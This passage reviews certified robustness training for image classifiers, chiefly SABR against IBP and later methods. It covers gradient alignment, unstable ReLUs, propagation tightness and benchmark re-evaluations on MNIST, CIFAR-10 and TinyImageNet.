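Researchers choose λ by its effect on accuracy, and measurements inside the trained networks help explain that effect. Müller and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 by the direction of the training gradient and by the share of ReLUs that are on, off or unstable. Later work measured how close interval bounds come to a network's exact output range.

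### Gradient alignment

If SABR constrains a network less than IBP does, its loss should conflict less with ordinary accuracy. To test this, Müller and colleagues trained one network with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.05, half the published value for this benchmark. For each network, they measured the cosine similarity between the weight gradient of its training loss and that of the plain cross-entropy, computed once at the unperturbed image and once at an attacked one. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

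| Training loss compared with | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at unperturbed images | 0.559 | 0.807 |
| Cross-entropy at attacked images | 0.805 | 0.906 |

Under plain gradient descent, a small step along the SABR gradient lowers the standard loss about 81% as much as the best step of the same length would. For IBP, the figure is 56%. Actual training uses Adam, so these percentages are only a guide.

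In Example A, box size changes the direction of the gradient for the neuron x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (1, 1 − 2λ), whereas the attacked point alone gives (1, 1). The cosine between the two is 0 at λ = 1, 0.71 at λ = 0.5 and 0.99 at λ = 0.1.

The SABR gradient matches the adversarial gradient partly because a SABR box with λ = 0.05 is close to a single attacked point. Its match with the standard gradient is more informative, since the unperturbed image does not enter the SABR loss. But each gradient comes from a different network, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the trained weights. Computing the losses on the same network would separate the two effects. The experiment also covers only a perturbation radius of 2/255, and the much larger boxes at 8/255 probably give gradients closer to those of IBP.

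### Active and unstable ReLUs

IBP training tends to switch ReLUs off, and a ReLU that is off for an image passes back no gradient for that image. Müller and colleagues counted the ReLUs in each state in three networks, both at the test images and, using interval bounds, over the whole perturbation ball. They averaged the results over layers and images.

| Training method | On at the image | On throughout the ball | Off throughout the ball | Unstable |
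|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

On unperturbed images, the SABR network has about 37% more active ReLUs than the IBP network and almost as many as the PGD network. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker regularisation. Over the perturbation ball, the SABR network has three times as many unstable ReLUs as the IBP network but only about one eighteenth as many as the PGD network, which leaves MN-BAB fewer cases to split.

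Interval bounds overstate instability, because a loose interval can contain zero even if the neuron never switches. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues therefore added a lower estimate by feeding 50 random inputs from the ball into each network and counting the ReLUs that changed state. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, between 1.37% (sampled) and 2.82% (interval bounds) of the ReLUs in their SABR network are unstable, compared with 0.97% to 1.26% for IBP. The lower estimate for SABR is above the upper estimate for IBP, so loose intervals cannot explain the whole difference.

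Judging by its layer sizes, a CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on a CIFAR-10 image. If the shares count all neurons equally, roughly 3,100 to 6,500 of them are unstable in the SABR network and 2,200 to 2,900 in the IBP network. Some of these have little influence on the output, but there are so many that verification can still run out of time, even though they are a small percentage of the network.

Fewer unstable neurons also make the loss smoother across the ball, since the network is linear wherever no ReLU switches. Mao and colleagues consistently found fewer switches after certified training than after adversarial training at the training radius. They suggest that this makes attacks easier and helps explain why weak attacks often suffice in certified training. In the SABR ablation, too, a single gradient step kept most of the benefit of the full attack.

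The share of active neurons is a less reliable measure of regularisation. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two later methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, had fewer active neurons than IBP but higher standard and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training could activate more neurons at the larger ε, but no certified training method could, including SABR. The higher share of active neurons that Müller and colleagues found at 2/255 may therefore not carry over to 8/255.

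### Propagation tightness

Neuron counts do not measure how much the interval rules exaggerate a network's output range. For this, Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness, which they write τ. The letter T stands for it below, not for the cost of a training step. For each output,

T = width of the smallest interval containing all outputs / width of the IBP interval.

T = 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its interval is far too wide. Multiplying all weights by a constant scales the IBP interval and the exact interval by the same factor, so T doesn't change. Shi and colleagues instead use "tightness" for the width of the IBP interval, which does change with the scale of the weights.

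In a network made only of linear layers, the exact output radius is the box's radius multiplied by W*, the absolute value of the product of all weight matrices. The IBP radius is the box's radius multiplied by W†, the product of the matrices' absolute values. Both intervals are centred on the network's output at the centre of the box.

Consider a network with two inputs of radius 1 and two hidden neurons,

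- u₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂
- u₂ = x₁ − 2x₂

and the outputs z₁ = u₁ + u₂ and z₂ = u₁ − u₂. Each input reaches each output along two paths, one through each hidden neuron. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

| From input to output | Path through u₁ | Path through u₂ | Entry of W* | Entry of W† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to z₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ to z₁ | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| x₁ to z₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
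| x₂ to z₂ | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The exact radius of z₁ is 3 + 1 = 4, but IBP gives 3 + 5 = 8, so T is 0.5. For z₂, the exact radius is 6 and IBP again gives 8, so T is 0.75. The excess comes entirely from the two rows where the paths have opposite signs. In each of these rows, IBP overestimates the radius by twice the smaller path weight in absolute value.

### When interval bounds are exact

IBP is exact for every input box only if no cancellation occurs. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. They call such a network propagation invariant. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition but perform poorly. Some networks with negative weights also meet it.

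Requiring IBP to be exact restricts what a network can compute. For any two inputs and two outputs with all weights involved nonzero, each hidden neuron lies on four paths between them. Each weight occurs twice in the product of the four path weights, so that product is positive. If IBP is exact, each path weight has the same sign as the corresponding end-to-end weight, so the product of the four end-to-end weights must also be positive.

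A network with outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ breaks this rule, because exactly one of its four end-to-end weights is negative. Any two outputs must respond to all inputs in the same direction or to all inputs in opposite directions. In a linear classifier of this kind, if one pixel raises two class scores, no other pixel can raise one and lower the other, though the scores can still change at different rates. For a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs of one row and one column of the end-to-end weight matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

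Setting some weights to zero can prevent cancellation. If the first layer passes x₁ and x₂ on separately, the second layer can compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ without cancellation, and T is 1. The same change makes IBP exact for the network in the table above, whose outputs are 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 5x₂. So T depends on the weights, and two networks that compute the same function can have different values of T. But keeping inputs separate takes many neurons, and a deeper network has to avoid cancellations over many more paths.

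### Tightness before training and the role of width

IBP bounds are far from exact in untrained networks. For two linear layers with independent Gaussian starting weights and d hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the expected exact width to the expected IBP width is approximately √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for d = 500. The ratio falls at least exponentially with depth. By their result, it is at most about 0.0002 for seven linear layers with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer. The scale of the starting weights does not affect the ratio, so the initialisation by Shi and colleagues, which rescales those weights, does not raise T. With ReLUs, the two-layer ratio is about √2 times higher in wide networks.

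Narrow layers also widen boxes, even when the bounds are exact. Suppose images of very high dimension vary in only k independent directions. A linear network with a layer of k neurons can reconstruct them perfectly. But Mao and colleagues show that, for randomly chosen directions, the smallest box around the outputs grows by a factor of about √(2k/π) and the IBP box by about 2k/π, or 8 and 64 for k = 100. This supports the use of wide networks in certified training. In their experiments, wider networks reached higher certified accuracy, with slightly lower T after IBP training.

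### Why IBP training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training tends to raise T under certain conditions. Let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy computed from IBP bounds at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem assumes that

- the network consists only of linear layers, and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1
- all entries of W† are positive, and W* and W† are differentiable with respect to the weights
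- near the current weights, the same ratio holds for every entry, so that W* = T · W† with a single positive T
- W* is much less sensitive to the weights than W†.

To make the last assumption precise, divide the length of each entry's gradient by the entry itself. The result for W* may be at most c times the result for W†, where c is below 1 and satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c. M is the largest row sum of W*, the largest factor by which the network widens a box with equal sides. Under these assumptions,

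⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇T⟩ ≤ 0 for every ε ≥ 0,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A small gradient step that lowers the gap between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss therefore does not lower T, to first order.

The proof uses the fact that T is the ratio of W* to W†. Because W* changes little with the weights, T rises mainly when W† shrinks. A smaller W† narrows the output intervals, which reduces the gap between the losses. Changing the weights also changes the ordinary outputs, which could widen the gap again, but the limit on c keeps this effect smaller than the gain from narrower intervals.

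These conditions are hard to meet. In the two-layer example above, the ratios of W* to W† are 1, 0.2, 0.33 and 1, so the single-ratio assumption fails. The sensitivity condition becomes stricter as the network reacts more strongly to its inputs, with c at most 0.28 for M = 1 and at most 0.046 for M = 10. The theorem covers only the gap R(ε) − R(0), but training also lowers R(0), which may reduce T.

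The result holds for any input distribution within the stated limits, so it also covers SABR's small boxes in linear networks, provided that the weight update treats the centre x′ as a constant. In that case, it concerns the gap between the SABR loss and the loss at x′. It does not show how much T rises, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a smaller λ.

According to the revised version of the paper, Mao and colleagues formalised all its theorems and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer. This makes an error in the proof unlikely, but it doesn't show whether trained networks meet the assumptions.

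### A local measure for ReLU networks

Computing T exactly for a ReLU network requires its exact output range, which is intractable for large networks. Mao and colleagues instead measure T locally, at a given input x. They note which ReLUs are on at x, remove the ones that are off, and treat the rest of the network as linear. Local tightness is the growth rate of the exact output width divided by that of the IBP width as the box around x grows from zero:

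T(x) = |∏ D W| 1 / (∏ D |W|) 1.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and the final 1 is a vector of ones. The products run over all layers, and the division is separate for each output.

In Example A, both hidden neurons are on at the input (0.5, 0.2), where the network computes 2x₁ − 2.5. The exact radius grows at a rate of 2 and the IBP radius at a rate of 4, so T is 0.5. At (0.2, 0.6), the second neuron is off and the network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2.5. Switching it off removes the only cancellation, so T is 1. At (0, 0), both ReLUs are at their switching point, so the local measure does not apply.

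The example suggests that IBP training could raise T either by aligning the signs of the weights or by switching neurons off. The low share of active neurons in IBP networks is consistent with the second route, but neither Müller and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues separate the two effects.

Local tightness ignores ReLUs that switch inside the box, so Mao and colleagues checked it against exact values from mixed integer linear programming on small three-layer networks. On MNIST, with networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for a PGD network, while the local measure consistently overestimated tightness by about 1.2% for an IBP network. The approximation should be less accurate for networks with many unstable neurons, such as large PGD networks on the full ball.

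### Tightness follows the radius of the small box

Mao and colleagues trained three-layer CIFAR-10 networks with IBP, SABR and PGD at perturbation radii ε from 0.00001 to 0.05 (about 13/255). With IBP and SABR, the tightness T rose with ε until IBP bounds were nearly exact, at T = 0.98. With PGD, T hardly changed. Up to ε = 0.005 (1.3/255), the constraint that comes with high tightness lowered both standard and certified accuracy. From ε = 0.01 (2.6/255), it still lowered standard accuracy but raised certified accuracy. The usual small radius for CIFAR-10, 2/255, lies between these two ranges.

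They then varied λ in SABR training of a CNN7 at 2/255. Reducing λ from 1 lowered T sharply and improved both accuracies until λ reached 0.4, where T fell below 0.5. That turning point is higher than the published λ of 0.1 and far higher than the best values in the search by Kaulen and colleagues. The time limit may partly explain this, since MN-BAB ran for up to 200 seconds per image in this experiment and up to 1,000 seconds in the paper's main accuracy comparison. A shorter limit should reduce certified accuracy most for networks trained with small boxes, because they take longer to verify.

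STAPS, the variant of SABR that uses PGD for the later layers, shows a similar but weaker trend. Using PGD for more layers lowered T further and raised both accuracies.

Mao and colleagues also trained three-layer networks with three values of λ and many values of ε. They found that T depends mainly on the radius of the small box, λε, and only weakly on ε itself. A network trained with λ = 0.4 at 2/255 should have about the same tightness as one trained with λ = 0.1 at 8/255, because both have a box radius of 0.8/255. The pattern also held on MNIST, except when ε was above 0.2, where smaller values of ε gave slightly higher T at the same box radius.

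This is the most direct evidence that SABR controls regularisation through the size of the propagated box. SABR can also raise ε while keeping the box small, whereas IBP needs a large box to train against large perturbations. The growth theorem covers only a fixed network, but these experiments show how the trained weights respond.

### Tightness and accuracy across methods

Mao and colleagues also compared five training methods, including COLT and IBP-R, on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT combines DeepZ bounds with an adversarial search and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R uses adversarial training with a larger attack radius and penalizes unstable ReLUs. It computes the penalty from interval bounds.

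| Method | ε | Tightness T | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
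| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R are published values, while Mao and colleagues trained the other networks themselves. Small differences between the two groups of networks may therefore reflect different set-ups.

At 2/255, SABR has a much lower T than IBP, and its standard accuracy is 12.6 points higher and its certified accuracy 6.4 points higher. At 8/255, T is nearly as high for SABR as for IBP, standard accuracy is only 6.0 points higher, and certified accuracy is almost the same. If the SABR networks used the published values of λ, the size of the boxes explains this. T rises with box radius across the four networks, from 0.182 at 0.2/255 to 0.803 at 2/255, 0.950 at 5.6/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. At 8/255, SABR's box is so large that it reduces regularisation only slightly.

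At each value of ε, methods with higher tightness have lower standard accuracy, but the two do not change in proportion. At 8/255, T rises by only 0.05 from PGD to COLT, while accuracy falls by 17.6 points. From SABR to IBP, T rises by 0.027 and accuracy falls by 6.0 points. Other differences between the methods must also affect accuracy, and COLT loses accuracy without using interval bounds.

The relation between tightness and certified accuracy depends on ε. At 2/255, IBP-R has a much lower T than SABR and higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR has the higher certified accuracy despite a much higher T. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared networks from several certified training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the smaller ε, networks with lower T consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had T close to 0. At the larger ε, the relation was unclear, and networks with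 similar T could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Even at small ε, the relation does not hold for all networks, because PGD networks have the lowest T of all but are practically impossible to certify.

Networks with low T can still be certifiable. The local measure drops the off neurons and treats the rest of the network as linear, so all the looseness it captures comes from cancellations between linear layers. These cancellations do not stop MN-BAB, whose main difficulty is unstable ReLUs, and SABR networks have few of those. On the four-layer network at 2/255, T is 0.182, which means that IBP intervals around a typical small box are about 5.5 times too wide. Interval bounds would certify few images for this network, yet MN-BAB certifies more images for it than for the IBP network. The same reasoning suggests that interval training may help certification at 8/255 mainly by keeping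 ReLUs stable, with high T as a side effect, but the experiments do not test this.

None of these results proves that high tightness causes the drop in accuracy. Changing λ changes T, but it also changes the share of active neurons, the position of the box and how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. For linear networks with nonzero weights, the sign conditions show how exact interval bounds limit what the network can compute. No theorem links intermediate values of T, such as 0.182, to a specific drop in accuracy. A direct test would have to change T while holding the other properties fixed, for example by adding T to the training loss.

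Box size also has little to do with some of SABR's certification failures. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified training methods, including SABR, certified each MNIST test image. At ε = 0.3, all six failed to certify 452 of the 10,000 images, although almost no image would fail six times if the methods' errors were independent. Their SABR network failed on 632 images, and the 452 shared failures make up about 72% of these. At ε = 0.1, all six methods failed on 93 of the 160 images that SABR failed to certify, or 58%. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently hard to certify, and that training on images in order of difficulty could help.

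## Benchmark results and later re-evaluations

In 2022, Müller and colleagues claimed that SABR outperformed all existing certified training methods on all commonly used benchmarks, in both standard and certified accuracy. Other researchers have since retrained and re-verified the same methods. On CIFAR-10, their results largely support the claim at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but at 8/255 SABR improves standard accuracy and hardly changes certified accuracy.

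### The results of 2022

Müller and colleagues trained the SABR networks themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers, using each method's best result on any architecture. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | COLT | IBP-R | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 98.83 / 97.76 | 99.2 / 97.1 | – | 99.23 / 98.22 |
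| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.18 / 92.98 | 97.3 / 85.7 | – | 98.75 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 78.4 / 60.5 | 78.19 / 61.97 | 79.24 / 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 51.7 / 27.5 | 51.43 / 27.87 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | 25.62 / 17.93 | – | – | 28.85 / 20.46 |

SABR has the highest figures in every row, but some of the margins are tiny. Its lead over IBP in certified accuracy at 8/255 is 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. Its lead over IBP is largest at 2/255, at 12.4 points in standard accuracy and 10.0 in certified accuracy. IBP-R is much closer there, trailing SABR by 1.05 points in standard accuracy and 0.87 in certified accuracy.

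None of the earlier methods did well at both CIFAR-10 radii. COLT and IBP-R come close to SABR at 2/255, but their certified accuracy is more than 7 points lower than SABR's at 8/255. IBP almost matches SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255 but falls far behind at 2/255. Müller and colleagues considered SABR's consistency across radii particularly promising. The adjustable λ probably explains this consistency.

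The SABR paper also reported relative improvements of more than 25% in some cases. If these are ratios of certified accuracies, gains that large occur only at 8/255 against COLT and IBP-R, the two weakest methods on that benchmark. The largest relative gain over the best earlier method on any benchmark is 14%, on TinyImageNet.

### Methods outside certified training

In 2022, SortNet already had higher certified accuracy than SABR at 8/255. SortNet is a network architecture that limits by construction how quickly the outputs can change with the input. It reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, 2.5 and 5.3 points more than SABR. On the other four benchmarks, SABR matched or beat SortNet on both measures, and the two tied at 93.40% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. At 2/255, SABR's standard accuracy was 11.5 points higher and its certified accuracy 5.9 points higher.

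The claim by Müller and colleagues concerns certified training methods, so SortNet does not contradict it. They also point out that a SortNet network can be robust to only one type of perturbation at a time. SortNet was still the better choice for someone who needed certificates at 8/255.

Randomised smoothing, another alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues made a preliminary comparison with a recent variant for the l-infinity ball. The variant's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, against 63.61% and 35.34% for their SABR networks. Müller and colleagues estimate that smoothing also makes inference about a hundred times slower.

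### Using the same verifier for every method

The 2022 comparison favours SABR over IBP and CROWN-IBP because Müller and colleagues verified their own networks with MN-BAB, while the figures they copied for those two methods came from less precise interval bounds. COLT and IBP-R had already used verifiers about as precise as MN-BAB. To check how much the choice of verifier mattered, they used MN-BAB to verify and attack the other methods' published CIFAR-10 networks.

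| ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.42% | 66.17% | 61.02% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.27% | 59.58% | 58.19% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.52% | 65.76% | 62.57% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.69% | 31.81% | 27.60% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 45.41% | 33.33% | 33.18% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 35.43% | 35.30% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.00% | 35.70% | 35.25% |

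The SABR figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison, so they apparently come from other training runs.

At 8/255, IBP certifies 35.30% of images and SABR 35.25%, a difference of five images. SABR's advantage at this radius is 3.1 points of standard accuracy. The claim that SABR has higher certified accuracy on every benchmark therefore does not hold at this radius when the same verifier is used for both networks.

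At 2/255, the precise verifier raises CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy from the published 53.97% to 58.19%. The comparison is not exact because the published network did not reproduce the standard accuracy reported in the CROWN-IBP paper. SABR still leads, since its certified accuracy of 62.57% exceeds the CROWN-IBP network's 59.58% accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on that network's certified accuracy.

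No IBP network for 2/255 was publicly available, so this experiment could not test SABR's largest lead. In their study of interval bound propagation, Mao and colleagues trained an IBP network for 2/255 and verified it with MN-BAB. It reached 67.93% standard and 55.85% certified accuracy, which reduces SABR's lead in certified accuracy from 10.0 to 7.0 points.

The verifier probably explains only part of this drop. The new IBP network also has 1.1 points more standard accuracy than the published one, so the network itself is better. The SABR figures in that comparison, 79.24% and 62.84%, match the published ones to two decimal places, so Mao and colleagues probably reused them. In that case, only IBP benefited from retraining.

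### Wider networks

In the same study, Mao and colleagues tested their prediction that IBP-based training needs wide layers, first on the CIFAR-10 training images at 2/255. With IBP training, the share of these images that interval bounds could certify rose steadily as they increased the width from half to 16 times the standard, although the gains diminished. Adding layers helped only up to a depth of seven.

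They then compared the test accuracy of IBP and SABR, and of IBP-R at 2/255. The table gives standard and certified accuracy for the standard network and the widest one tested.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard width | Wider network | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83 / 98.10 | 98.86 / 98.23 | 4 |
| | SABR | 98.99 / 98.20 | 98.99 / 98.32 | 4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44 / 93.26 | 97.66 / 93.35 | 4 |
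| | SABR | 98.82 / 93.38 | 98.48 / 93.85 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 | 2 |
| | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 | 2 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 | 2 |
| | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 | 2 |
| | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 | 2 |

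Mao and colleagues write that greater width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but their table has one exception, IBP at 8/255, where it falls by 0.19 points. SABR gains between 0.12 and 0.83 points. Mao and colleagues note that these gains are similar in size to what several years of new training methods had achieved.

Width also changes how the methods compare. At 8/255 and standard width, SABR certifies 0.05 points less than IBP, as in the experiment by Müller and colleagues. At double width it certifies almost a point more, because only SABR benefits from the extra width. At 2/255, widening helps IBP-R most. The wide SABR network still certifies 1.25 points more than the wide IBP-R network, but its standard accuracy is now 0.57 points lower.

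On the small four-layer network that COLT and IBP-R originally used, SABR had lower standard and certified accuracy than IBP-R at 2/255. SABR's 2022 lead over IBP-R therefore depended partly on its larger network.

### Retraining and retuning every method

The most systematic re-evaluation is *CTBENCH*, in which Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one library, trained CNN7 networks with each, and verified them all with MN-BAB. They tuned every method, including the older ones, and argue that earlier papers made new methods look better by comparing them with poorly tuned baselines.

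The comparison includes the methods from 2022 as well as TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. The figures are again standard and certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.94 / 98.21 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.11 / 98.47 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
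| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

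Among six methods, SABR ranks second in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, third on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on MNIST at 0.1, and fifth on the other two benchmarks. MTL-IBP ranks first on both CIFAR-10 benchmarks and on TinyImageNet, and it has higher standard accuracy than SABR on all five.

SABR's certified accuracy improved on all five benchmarks compared with the original paper, but IBP's improved more. The next table shows SABR's lead over IBP, in percentage points, before and after retuning.

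| Benchmark | Standard, 2022 | Standard, *CTBENCH* | Certified, 2022 | Certified, *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12.40 | 10.37 | 9.99 | 7.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.93 | 3.81 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

SABR's lead in certified accuracy shrinks on every benchmark, and on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 SABR falls behind. At 2/255 the lead is still 7.6 points, close to the 7.0 points in the width study, although the two studies used different training settings. SABR's advantage in standard accuracy remains on every benchmark.

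Other methods' leads shrank as well as SABR's. In the published results for MNIST at 0.3, IBP failed to certify 8.15% more images than the best method. After retuning, the gap was 2.48%.

Retuning can raise certified accuracy as much as using a larger network. At 2/255, the retuned SABR network reaches 63.61% certified accuracy at standard width, while the double-width network in the earlier study reached 63.28%. These numbers come from single training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better. At 8/255, the five best methods are within 0.3 points of each other.

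Mao and colleagues also observe that certified training can beat PGD training even in accuracy under attack. At 8/255, their SABR network reaches 36.11% and their PGD network 35.93%. This comparison depends heavily on the baseline, since EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, reaches 42.48% in the same benchmark, and a PGD-trained CNN7 that De Palma used in 2026 reaches 41.62%.

### Conflicting results on TinyImageNet

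In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is 6.8 points higher than SABR's, by far the largest gap between the two methods. The tuning procedure probably caused much of this gap, because it could raise SABR's λ above its published value but not lower it. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network withstood attacks on 21.16% of images, and MN-BAB certified 20.96%.

A gap of only 0.2 points suggests that the network was over-regularised. The verifier certified almost every image that withstood the attack, so a smaller box could have raised accuracy under attack and left the verifier more images to certify. For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues tested three values of the mixing coefficient, all between 0.01 and 0.05, which already put little weight on the IBP loss.

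De Palma's later runs support this explanation. His SABR networks for TinyImageNet average 41.13% standard and 26.46% certified accuracy over four training runs, which is 10.6 and 5.5 points better than in *CTBENCH*. His MTL-IBP networks reach 41.20% and 26.37%, which closes the gap between the two methods. The joint search by Kaulen and colleagues also supports the explanation, since it selected far smaller boxes for this dataset.

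MTL-IBP's smaller lead over SABR at 2/255 in *CTBENCH* is also absent from De Palma's runs, where SABR certifies 63.54% and MTL-IBP 63.21%. This difference is smaller than the ±0.46-point margin of his 95% confidence interval for SABR.

At 8/255, by contrast, both studies agree. De Palma's SABR and MTL-IBP networks certify almost the same share of images (35.16% and 35.06%), but MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is 1.9 points higher, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. At small radii, SABR matches MTL-IBP, which is a simpler mixture.

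### Distillation from robust teachers

The two main advances of 2026 both add knowledge distillation to certified training, so that a student network learns to imitate a teacher that has already been trained. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 88.23% standard accuracy and withstands attacks on 73.26% of images, but his verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

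In February 2026, De Palma proposed training the student to reproduce the teacher's features, the inputs to its last linear layer. His main method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, which mixes the logit differences at the attacked point with their IBP bounds on the whole ball before computing the cross-entropy, whereas MTL-IBP computes the two losses separately and then mixes them. CC-Dist adds a term that compares the teacher's features on the unperturbed image with a similar mixture of the student's features and their interval bounds.

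De Palma also designed a version for each of three other losses, including SABR. SABR-Dist uses the interval bounds on the student's features over the small box, which SABR already computes. For each feature, it squares the distance from the teacher's value to the further end of the student's interval. If the interval is 0.2 to 0.6 and the teacher's value is 0.5, the feature contributes 0.3² = 0.09. SABR-Dist sums these contributions, multiplies the sum by a small factor, and adds the result to the SABR loss. The added term therefore encourages both narrow intervals and features close to the teacher's.

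The table gives mean standard and certified accuracy, over six training runs for CC-IBP and four for the other losses.

| Benchmark | Training loss | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 81.22 / 64.33 |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 81.69 / 64.09 |
| | IBP-R | 79.55 / 60.84 | 80.96 / 61.74 |
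| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.34 / 35.16 | 53.14 / 35.11 |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.22 / 35.06 | 54.86 / 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 41.13 / 26.46 | 43.92 / 27.31 |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.20 / 26.37 | 43.85 / 27.26 |
| | IBP-R | 41.10 / 25.95 | 44.19 / 27.02 |

Distillation raises SABR's standard accuracy by 1.8 points at 2/255 and 2.8 points on TinyImageNet, both clearly more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy rises by 0.8 and 0.9 points, but these gains are less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. At 8/255, certified accuracy does not improve, and the 0.8-point gain in standard accuracy is within the variation between runs.

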